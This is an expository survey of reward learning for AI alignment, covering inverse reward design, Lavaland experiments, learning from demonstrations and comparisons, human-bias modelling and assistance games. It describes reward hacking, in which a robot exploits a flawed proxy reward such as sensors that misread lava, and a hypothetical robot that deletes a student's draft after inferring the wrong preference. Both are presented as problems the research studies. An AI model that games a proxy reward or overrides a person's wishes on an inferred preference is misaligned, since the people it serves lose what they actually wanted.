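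Filan pressed Hadfield-Menell on this in the interview, since maximising the expected value is the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell attributed the problem to the prior. His team had used a normal distribution, which makes very good and very bad surprises equally likely, but he thinks the real risks are skewed towards bad outcomes. If the robot gave unfamiliar ground a 5% chance of a reward of −10 per cell and otherwise assumed a reward of zero, the shortcut would average −1.0, and maximising the expected value would also lead to the detour. Worst-case planning produces similar caution without requiring such a prior.

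However, the amount of caution is somewhat arbitrary, because the robot takes the worst case over a sample of candidates, and a larger sample contains worse ones. With a normal distribution, the lowest of ten draws is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of a thousand is more than 3 below.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty that does not depend on the sample size. On a small map with one tile of unknown reward, an agent that had inferred its reward from demonstrations valued crossing the tile at 8.0 and going around it at 5.2. When the agent subtracted two standard deviations of its uncertainty, the value of crossing fell to 2.7, so the agent went around.

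Another choice is whether to take the worst case over a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route has one cell of lava and one of ice. One candidate reward function assigns −0.5 to lava and +0.5 to ice, and another reverses these values. Both candidates total 0 over the whole route, but taking the lower value at each step gives a total of −1.0. The stepwise method is more pessimistic, but it produces an ordinary reward function that standard planners can use.

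### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Adding a constant to all of a candidate's values doesn't change its posterior probability, so a sampled candidate can include any constant. This is harmless when the robot averages over candidates, because each constant raises or lowers every route equally, but it can ruin a worst-case comparison. Suppose one candidate from the lava example has lava at −0.5 and another has lava at 0, and the second also has −5 added to all its values.

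| | Lava at −0.5 | Lava at 0, constant of −5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt route | −0.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Lava shortcut | −1.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |

The robot now prefers the lava. The −5 is unrelated to Alice's preferences, but it makes the second candidate the worst case for both routes, so the possibility that lava is bad doesn't affect the robot's choice.

The solution is to pick one behaviour as a reference and set its value to zero under every candidate. If the reference is the dirt route, the shortcut is worth −0.4 under one candidate and +0.6 under the other, so the robot stays on the dirt. If the reference is the shortcut, the dirt route is worth +0.4 and −0.6, so the robot crosses the lava. In both cases, the robot follows the reference behaviour unless another is better under every candidate.

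Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that he took a long time to find out why. He learned that a designer who wants a robot to act differently when it is unsure has to specify what it should do then. This partly answers Filan's earlier worry about predictability. Filan finds the text editor Emacs, which does what he types, more predictable than Google, which guesses what he means, and he would like powerful AI systems to be predictable. In IRD, the designer's choice of reference point is the predictable part.

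The team tried three reference points. With the starting state as the reference, an unsure robot tends to stay where it is. With the feature counts from the development environment, it tries to take the kind of route it would have taken there. The third scores each route against all the others available on the new map.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on Lavaland, a grid version of Alice's story. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava. One robot took the proxy literally, and two others used IRD with worst-case planning, each with a different approximation to the normalising constant. There were four conditions:

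- Side effects: the robot can recognise lava, but the designer's proxy was written for a map without any.
- Reward hacking: the robot has two sensors that agree about every cell on the training map. On the test map, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- Raw observations: the robot has no lava detector and receives 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain. A linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target turns these numbers into a reward.
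- Classifier features: a classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on the label.

In the first two conditions, the IRD robots touched lava less often than the literal robot. In the reward-hacking condition, a proxy based on either sensor produces the same behaviour in training. The two proxies assign different rewards to lava, so the cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

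The result was much the same with raw observations, which is more impressive because nothing in the robot's input is labelled as lava. Dirt, grass and target produce only certain combinations of the 50 numbers, so the training map leaves the weights for other combinations uncertain. Lava produces unfamiliar combinations, the candidate reward functions assign them different values, and the worst case is bad enough to keep the robot away.

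All the robots did worse with classifier features. The classifier gives each lava cell one of the familiar labels, so there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell a "target". IRD then has to infer the intended objective from behaviour planned on those labels, which omit most of what made lava look unusual.

These experiments are weaker evidence than they may appear. The only unfamiliar terrain was lava, so caution could only help, and a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The researchers also chose their planning method beforehand by comparing six versions on the side-effect and reward-hacking tasks. Taking the worst case at each step was much more reliable than taking it over the whole route. The researchers suspect this is because the sample then needs only one pessimistic candidate for each terrain, rather than a single candidate that is pessimistic about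 all of them. The feature counts from the training map were the best reference point, probably because the test maps were so similar to it. The designers were also simulated, and the proxy was random in the first two conditions.

### Reading a reward function as a speaker's choice of words

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD to the way people interpret language. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are. The sentence does not strictly imply this, but a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation, and models of it have the same structure as IRD. In these models, a literal listener takes words at face value, a speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener infers the meaning from that choice. These roles correspond to the literal robot, the designer and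 the IRD robot, and the normalising constant sums over the reward functions that the designer could have written instead.

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the link. In its simulations, a speaker helps a listener choose mushrooms, either by telling it to pick a particular one or by describing what a feature such as blueness is worth. The speaker may be thinking only of the present patch or also of many future ones. Speakers who think only of the present patch often give instructions, while those who think further ahead prefer descriptions. If the listener knows how far ahead the speaker is thinking, its inference is the same as IRD. This listener's advantage over a literal one is largest when the speaker is thinking only of the present patch.

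If the speaker is thinking of one patch and the listener assumes more, the listener generalises too far and does worse than it would by taking the words literally. A listener that also treats the number of patches the speaker has in mind as unknown draws more cautious conclusions and avoids this problem. Sumers and colleagues did not test their model on people.

Alice's robot would make the equivalent mistake if it thought she had considered lava when she hadn't. Suppose it wrongly believes that her test map included the two-cell lava shortcut beside the six cells of dirt. Her reward function gives lava zero and would have sent the robot across it. With $\beta = 10$, a designer who thought lava was worth −0.5 a cell would write a function with this result less than 2% of the time, while a designer who thought it harmless or good would do so almost always. The robot's probability that lava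 is bad therefore drops from 33% to under 1%. If it then takes the worst case over a modest sample of candidates, the sample may well contain none in which lava is bad.

IRD therefore depends on knowing the development environment. In his conversation with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described two ways to understand it. It can be the set of places where the developers tested the system, such as a warehouse full of mock living rooms for a household robot, and a company will have a record of those. Or it can be the environment the designer had in mind, which the robot would have to estimate. He added that IRD leaves out a potentially large source of information, because people choose test environments partly to show what they care about.

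### Asking for more than one reward function

A single reward function can at best reveal which of the available behaviours the designer likes most. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, learn more about her preferences by asking her to choose the best reward function from each of several small sets. In their example, Alice wants software that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her reward function until the program correctly picks a $7 non-stop flight, and never notices that the reward function ignores overnight flights. The method then offers her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One leads to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the $8 one reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

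If the designer is perfectly reliable, naming the best of three behaviours conveys at most 1.6 bits, and ranking all three conveys up to $\log_2 3! = 2.6$ bits. With ten behaviours, the maximums are 3.3 and 21.8 bits.

The program chooses each question by the mutual information between the answer and the true reward, which is the uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if her true reward were known. If she doesn't care which of two flights she gets, her answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but knowing her preferences wouldn't make it any easier to predict, so the question provides zero bits of information.

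Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flight shopping and on a ten-by-ten grid with hot objects to approach and cold ones to avoid. They measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in 100 new environments. Full IRD, in which the designer chooses from all the reward functions at once, did best on the first question, but small random sets overtook it after as few as five questions. Well-chosen sets did much better than random ones, and a way of building them that took little computation matched a search through 10,000 random sets. The answers came from a simulated designer who behaved exactly as the program assumed, so real people could be harder to learn from. The method also can't learn the value of something that never appears in the training environment, such as lava.

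*Assisted Robust Reward Design* proposes environments instead of reward functions, and can overcome that last limit if an environment in its pool contains lava. It keeps a set of candidate true rewards, updates the set with the IRD model each time the designer revises her reward, and shows her the environment predicted to narrow the set most.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, without worrying whether it works in the others. The robot multiplies the likelihoods together to find a true reward that explains all of them:

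$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N})\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{n=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_n \mid w, \tilde M_n)$$

Hadfield-Menell reports three studies of this approach with people recruited online. In one, 30 people set weights with sliders for five grid maps, and in another, 60 people did the same for a robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both working on one environment at a time and writing a single function for all of them. In both studies, working on one environment at a time was faster and produced rewards that did better on new environments. In the grid study, people rated it 5.49 for ease on average, against 2.35 for writing the single function. Applying IRD to the single function improved it in that study, but it still did worse than the rewards made one environment at a time. The participants were copying a route on the screen, so the studies show that people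 can write a reward that produces a given behaviour, not that they can express their own wishes.

The third study, with 80 people, compared maps on which many settings of the weights produce the desired route with maps on which very few do. People finished the maps with many solutions faster, but the rewards inferred from the maps with few solutions had lower regret. Finding weights that work is harder on a map that rules out most reward functions, but those weights provide more evidence about the intended reward.

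More recent methods still treat a written reward as reliable only in familiar situations, but often drop the Bayesian inference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a learned correction to the written reward, based on people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. Training keeps the correction near zero for pairs that the written reward already ranks as people do. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens learning in situations where the written reward is likely to be wrong.

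*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is closer to worst-case planning. It considers all true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy over the situations a trusted policy visits, and guards against the worst of them. The trusted policy takes the place of the development environment. Situations this policy rarely visits have little effect on the correlation, so the worst-case true reward can be very low there.

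### When the true reward is not among the candidates

Bayes' rule only shifts probability between the candidate rewards it starts with. The 2017 version of IRD considers only weighted sums of features, and whether a weighted sum can represent the true reward depends on the features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain as red, green and blue values. On their maps, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so any weighted sum of the colour values gives the target the same reward as lava and grass combined. A candidate that gives the target +1 and grass −0.3 must therefore give lava +1.3. Worst-case planning doesn't help, because every candidate with the right rewards for grass and the target gives lava the same wrong reward.

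Mindermann and colleagues found this kind of false confidence experimentally. When the true reward depended on combinations of features but the program assumed a weighted sum, it became nearly certain of its answer and performed badly in new environments. When the candidates could include combinations, it performed well, even though the designer still answered questions only about weighted sums. So the questions can stay simple if the set of candidates is rich enough.

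The model of the designer can be wrong too. IRD assumes that her mistakes are random and that she makes serious ones less often. The people who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty often made a systematic mistake instead, because they did not consider how the rewards would add up. IRD would treat the function that kept the creature hungry beside the water as evidence that the designer wanted the creature to stay there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave errors of this kind to future work.

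The remaining obstacle is computation, since the robot has to solve planning problems to infer what the designer wants. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the Bayesian inference available then was not good enough to track uncertainty about goals in a system capable enough to be dangerous. He thought that building current systems this way would not meaningfully reduce the risk from such systems, and that the models were mainly useful for showing which research to pursue.

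## Demonstrations, comparisons and other human feedback as evidence

Inverse reward design treats a written reward function as a choice among the functions a designer could have written. People also show what they want by doing a task themselves, picking the better of two attempts or pushing a robot's arm out of the way, and researchers have applied the same kind of inference to all of these.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

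Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, is one of the most established of these methods. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* why a robot might need the reward function and not just a copy of the person's behaviour. The robot may have to do the task better than the person, or in a setting the person never demonstrated. A reward function is also usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy is.

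The earliest methods for inferring a reward function from demonstrations selected the one under which the demonstrated behaviour scored higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. That works best if the demonstrator makes no mistakes, so later methods mostly assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who is more likely to choose better options but sometimes chooses worse ones.

### Feedback as a choice among options

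Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this assumption to almost any feedback. They model each piece of feedback as a choice. To interpret it, a robot needs to know which options the person chose from and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability that a person who wants $r$ picks option $c^*$ from the set $\mathcal{C}$ is then

$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

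Here $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, and $\xi$ is a route the robot might take under that behaviour. The constant $\beta$ and the use of Bayes' rule are the same as in inverse reward design.

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two routes | The two routes | The route itself |
| Demonstrates a route | Every route she could have taken | The route itself |
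| Pushes a moving robot arm | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Writes a reward function | Every function she could have written | What the robot does under that function in the development environment |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she might have used | Any route that obeys it, all equally likely |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot or carrying on |
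| Rewards or punishes | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |

Jeon and colleagues treat punishment differently from ordinary reinforcement learning, which would take a −1 as the value of what the robot did. They point to studies in which people judged a robot by comparison with what they expected of it, so a −1 may mean only that the robot usually does better.

When a person compares routes, the robot knows her options because it offered them. When she demonstrates a route instead, she can choose from far more routes than anyone could show her, but the robot has to assume what her options were. It may assume the wrong set, just as it can wrongly assume that Alice had considered lava.

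Suppose, as before, that the robot is unsure whether Alice minds grass more than dirt or minds both equally, and that $\beta$ is 10. It can still reach the target over dirt or grass, or stay at home.

| Feedback | Probability if she minds grass more | Probability if she minds both equally |
|---|---|---|
| She writes the reward function that produces the dirt route | 93.6% | 4.7% |
| She drives the dirt route herself | 93.6% | 4.7% |
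| She picks the dirt route over the grass route | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| She pushes the robot off the grass route onto the dirt route | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| She picks the dirt route over staying at home | 98.2% | 98.2% |

Writing the function and driving the route are equally strong evidence here because each of the three functions she could write stands for one of the three routes. The push gives the same evidence as the comparison because she could only push the robot onto the dirt or leave it alone. A push on a real arm also has a direction and a size, so a gentle push suggests she did not want a bigger change. None of these corrections would show how much she values the target, since every corrected path still ends there.

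Jeon and colleagues also justify using the Boltzmann formula, starting from the economist Herbert Simon's proposal that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose a robot knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Of all the probability distributions with that shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the most entropy, so it adds the least further information about how the person chooses. If Alice minds grass more, $\beta = 10$ corresponds to an average shortfall of about 0.02 on this map, and $\beta = 1$ to about 0.2. The argument suits someone whose mistakes have no known pattern, but many human mistakes do have one.

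### How many bits a choice carries

The ceiling on what a written reward can convey applies to any choice. If a person gives answer $c$ from $N$ options, its mutual information with the reward function is

$$I(r;c)=H(c)-H(c\mid r)\;\le\;H(c)\;\le\;\log_2 N$$

$H(c)$ is the robot's uncertainty about the answer before the human gives it, and $H(c\mid r)$ is the uncertainty it would still have if it knew the reward function. A comparison between two options therefore conveys at most one bit, a choice among eight routes at most three, and a choice among a thousand at most about ten.

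Most answers convey less than one bit. When Alice compares the dirt and grass routes with $\beta = 10$, the robot starts with one bit of uncertainty about her answer. Even if it knew what she wanted, 0.28 bits would remain because she might choose the wrong route by mistake, so her answer conveys 0.72 bits. With $\beta = 1$, it conveys only 0.016 bits. A comparison between the dirt route and staying at home conveys nothing at any $\beta$. Her demonstration could convey up to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, but it also conveys only 0.72 because the extra option of staying at home barely helps the robot distinguish the two candidates.

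Demonstrations are especially informative when there are many sensible routes. On a 25-by-25 grid, about 32 trillion shortest routes connect opposite corners, so one demonstration can convey at most about 45 bits. It actually conveys far less, because few of those routes are best under any plausible reward function.

Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations with comparisons on eight grids of this size, four for training and four for testing. The reward was a weighted sum of each cell's red, green and blue values. A simulated person answered ten questions without error, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations narrowed the candidate rewards quickly and then stalled, while comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed them further. A robot that chose the better kind of question each time combined the speed of demonstrations with the precision of comparisons.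 It asked for demonstrations first and comparisons later, an order chosen by hand in two earlier projects on robot motion and Atari games.

This is likely because a demonstration shows only which route is best. Once all the remaining candidate reward functions have the same best route between every available pair of points, more demonstrations add nothing, but a comparison of two inferior routes can still distinguish between the candidates. The experiment left out human error and the time each answer takes, so it does not show which kind of feedback is most useful for the time real people spend giving it.

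A robot can also combine different kinds of feedback. If each piece depends only on the reward function, the robot multiplies their probabilities, as it does with several written rewards. In a case study by Jeon and colleagues, a robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. The researchers considered 1,371 possible weightings. Singling out one of them takes 10.4 bits, or at least eleven comparisons. They began with a written reward that worked in two training environments, but many weightings that fitted it made the arm behave badly in two others. One improved movement and one comparison then ruled out enough weightings that all the remaining ones produced correct behavior in all four environments. This took fewer than eleven answers because the written reward had already ruled out many weightings and the researchers did not need to narrow the rest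 to one.

The type of feedback a person chooses is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off could have nudged it instead, and presumably thought a nudge would not be enough. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between types of feedback a meta-choice.

Comparisons can also cover situations that nobody has experienced. The method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use for pandemic rules and insulin doses relies on comparisons of imagined outcomes, each described by only a few quantities. A person might choose between a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases and a looser one with more. The two outcomes differ in at most two quantities, to make the trade-off easier to judge. With simulated answers, the method did as well per answer as one that compared real behaviour. Two language models draw up the list of quantities in conversation, so the questions can cover an unfamiliar hazard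 only if it affects something on the list.

### Preferences in the state of the world

People also leave evidence of what they want without giving any feedback, because they arrange the world to suit themselves. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed a method for using this evidence. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot can see that the vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time.

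Suppose half of the convenient routes across the room would have knocked the vase over. Someone who did not care about the vase would have had a 50% chance of leaving it standing after one crossing and a 1 in 1,024 chance after ten. Someone who cared would almost always have left it standing. If the robot starts out 50% sure that Alice cares, seeing the vase intact makes it 67% sure after one crossing and 99.9% sure after ten. The robot learns nothing about whether she cares about the carpet, since a carpet looks the same whether or not anyone has walked on it.

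The general method considers each candidate reward function and adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the present state $s_0$:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in }s_0}p(\text{past}\mid\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ holds the weights of the candidate reward function, and the probability of each past is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational Alice with those weights would have produced it. The robot picks the weights that best explain the state, using a prior to keep them moderate, and adds the resulting reward to the one Alice specified.

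Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where the specified reward usually left something out. The robot went round the vase and a moving toy train, whereas a robot penalized for any change to its surroundings broke the train at once to keep its position from changing. When the robot had no specified task and found two apples in a basket, it went on picking apples. In another world, where one of two batteries was missing and the train was running, the robot put the remaining battery into the train when the train needed it. Penalties for side effects discouraged this because using up a battery is irreversible.

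The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Her behaviour then provided no evidence about the vase, so the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started, because she would have passed the vase from some of the possible starting points.

If the robot overestimates how long Alice has been there, the intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she cares about vases, but two apples become weaker evidence that she wants apples, since she could have picked many more. The method therefore tends to be better at learning what to avoid than what to do. It also needs a list of features and full knowledge of how the environment works, which is realistic only in small simulations. It cannot learn that a person wants something that would happen without anyone's help.

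### When the model of the person is wrong

All these calculations depend on the model of how people choose, and people make systematic mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. If a robot assumes that people make only random errors, it cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. If the robot assumes that the student overvalues short-term pleasure, it may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

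Systematic mistakes do not average out, because under the model each repetition is independent evidence. Suppose someone values a distant reward at 2 and a nearby one at 1, but always gives in to the nearby one. With $\beta = 2$, each lapse is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely if the values are swapped. After five lapses the ratio is about 22,000, and the robot is almost certain that the person values the nearby reward more.

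In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), fifty people watched several episodes of an agent's choices and judged whether it preferred a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop. Most said the café, and a model that allowed for realistic flaws in the agent's decisions inferred the same preference. The results gave little support to the idea that people assume whatever someone chooses most often is what they value most.

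A bias that the robot knows about can even help it infer rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person stands near a hole, with rewards of 1 and 4 in different directions. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of where the larger reward is, so the movement gives no information about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows the person is an optimist can infer its location from a single step.

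### Summed reward or regret

Comparisons raise a similar problem, because researchers have to decide what people are comparing. Most methods assume that a person shown two clips of behaviour prefers the one with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

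$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\sum_{t} r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward that an agent can still earn from state $s$. A clip of perfect decisions has zero regret, and every mistake adds to it.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the agent starts four steps from its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer each clip half the time. The regret of the first clip is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The second clip ends six steps from the goal, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4, and the regret model with $\beta = 1$ predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip. In the paper's example, one car speeds towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The speeding car has the higher summed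 reward because the scrape is penalised and the crash has not happened yet.

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, an unlimited supply of comparisons is enough to recover a reward function with the right best policies. If people judge by summed reward, it may not be:

- Let a safe action earn 0 and a gamble earn either −10 or a prize, with equal chances. Someone who judges by sums and never errs ranks the prize above the safe action and the loss below it, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is a bad bet at 9 and a good one at 11. (If the person sometimes errs, the frequency of the errors reveals how far apart the rewards are, so some noise helps.)
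- Changing a reward of −1 per step to +1 raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount. Comparisons therefore cannot separate the two reward functions, but an agent with the second one will avoid reaching the goal, so that it can keep taking steps.
- If every clip is one step long, summed reward gives no information about how much the person discounts the future.

The researchers then tested both models on people. Participants learned a delivery game in which a van earned +50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, the dataset held 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average prediction error was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. In bits, the summed-reward model reduced the uncertainty about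 each answer by about 0.1 and the regret model by a little under 0.2, out of a possible 1. Both reductions are small, partly because participants could also answer that two clips were equally good, which neither model could predict.

Despite this, both models produced near-optimal driving whenever they had about 180 answers or more. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of answers specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without that batch. But the test used one small game, and the participants had just learned its true reward. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks.

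### Teaching people to fit the model

Researchers can also try to change how people answer instead of improving the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this in the same delivery game.

First, they displayed each clip's summed reward or regret beside it, without telling people to use it. Each group had between 39 and 43 participants. The answers of people who saw one of these numbers fitted the model that matched it significantly better than a control group's answers did. Reward functions learned from these answers also produced near-optimal driving more often in nearly every comparison. Displaying the numbers isn't possible in practice, because anyone who could do it would already have the reward function.

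Next, ten people learned to calculate summed reward, ten learned to calculate regret, and ten received no training. Both kinds of training made people's answers fit the intended model better. Training on regret also led to better reward functions, but the functions learned after training on summed reward performed comparatively poorly, so answers that fit a model closely are not necessarily more useful.

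In a new game with different rewards, people trained to sum rewards still did so, but people trained on regret answered no differently from the control group. The regret-trained group reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect they were tired. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people's answers already fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained to sum rewards fitted the summing model.

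The third method, rewording the question, is the cheapest. It had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

The researchers aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could check the results because they had taught participants the true reward, in points. When people judge by their own values, there is no known reward to check against, so it would be harder to tell whether training had helped them express their preferences more clearly or had changed what they want.

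### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

A more ambitious plan is to let the robot work out a person's biases from the same data as their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is impossible without further assumptions, and they argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rescue it. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A person's behaviour depends on two hidden things, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy: $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The robot sees only $\pi$.
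2. Any reward function fits any behaviour. For every $R$ there is a planner that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. Watching the person in more environments does not help, since this is true even if the robot knows exactly what they would do in every situation.
3. Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Here, simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair $(p, R)$. Any pair that fits must be able to generate $\pi$, so it cannot be much simpler than $\pi$ itself.
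4. Three absurd pairs are about that simple. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, they are perfectly rational and want exactly the actions they take, each for its own sake. In the last, they hate every action they take and always choose the worst. Turning $\pi$ into any of these takes only a few lines of code.
5. Take a sensible pair, and reverse both the reward function and the planner's use of it. The person now wants the opposite of what they seemed to want and is bad at getting it. The behaviour is identical, and the program is longer by little more than a pair of minus signs.
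6. A sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the details of human bias. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even within one person.

A robot that prefers simple explanations would therefore favour the absurd pairs, and could not tell a sensible pair from its reverse. Whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits everything it has seen.

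The sixth step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture with qualitative arguments, since a formal definition of "sensible" would come close to solving the problem. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is very short. The reversal in step 5 needs only a language in which a minus sign is easy to write, so it is much harder to avoid by changing the language.

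The reversal also applies to the Boltzmann formula. Because $e^{\beta r} = e^{(-\beta)(-r)}$, someone who wants $r$ and usually chooses well behaves exactly like someone who wants $-r$ and usually chooses badly. Researchers rule out the second reading by assuming that $\beta$ is positive. This assumption adds only one bit of information, but no amount of observation could provide it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions and point out that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

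An assumption of this kind could also concern how a person reaches decisions. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a full house. She may want his money and have worked out that her hand will probably win, or she may want to charm him by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. Her call therefore fits two opposite reward functions. Someone who could see the procedure in her head could tell whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided they knew which part of her brain represented what.

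### What weak assumptions can add

Shah and colleagues accept the impossibility result and ask how little one has to assume to avoid it. They first assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This is not enough, because the reversed pair also satisfies it, so they add one of two assumptions. One is that the person is close to optimal, which excludes the reversed pair because its planner is about as bad as possible. The other is that the robot knows what the person wanted in some tasks, so it can learn how they plan from those tasks and then infer what they want in others.

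Each assumption leads to a different algorithm, but both use a neural network in place of the person's planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. If some rewards are known, the researchers train the network to reproduce the person's behaviour on those tasks. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function on each new task until the network's output matches what the person did. If no rewards are known, they train the network and the reward functions together but keep the network close to an optimal planner.

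They tried this on simulated demonstrators in a small navigation task. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some were overconfident or too worried about slipping, and some gave in to a small reward near their path. Others foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. A robot that expected only random errors could mistake this detour for dislike of the place they avoided.

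Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but a neural network is only an approximate planner, and the errors this introduced far outweighed the gain. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better, even in the easier setting where the robot knew some of the rewards. Assuming that the demonstrator was near-optimal made the method more robust to different kinds of demonstrator, but it suffered from the same approximation errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that for the foreseeable future robots will need some known human biases built in and the rest learned from data. The networks of 2019 were weak planners, and better ones would reduce these errors. But someone would still have to say what the demonstrator wanted in the training tasks, or vouch that the demonstrator was good at getting it.

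## Learning the objective while acting

Most of the methods so far gather evidence about the true reward, settle on an estimate and then let the robot act on it. This uses up people's time on situations that may never arise. Suppose Alice's robot could meet any of 1,000 unfamiliar kinds of ground but will meet only three. To tell it in advance which ones are safe, Alice would have to give 1,000 yes-or-no answers. If the robot asks when it reaches the edge of each, she gives three. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* adds that people usually define rewards and record demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what the agent needs to be told.

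The bound that Marklund and colleagues proved does not apply to a robot that keeps learning what people want while it works.

### Two players and one reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a robot, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that stands for what the person wants. She knows $\theta$ from the start, and the robot has only a prior over its possible values. Both players try to maximise

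$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a^{H}_t,a^{R}_t;\theta)\right]$$

where $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the robot's actions at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Nobody has to program the robot to ask questions or the person to teach. Both do so if it raises the shared total. In an interview for Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that he regards inverse reward design as an example of such a game too.

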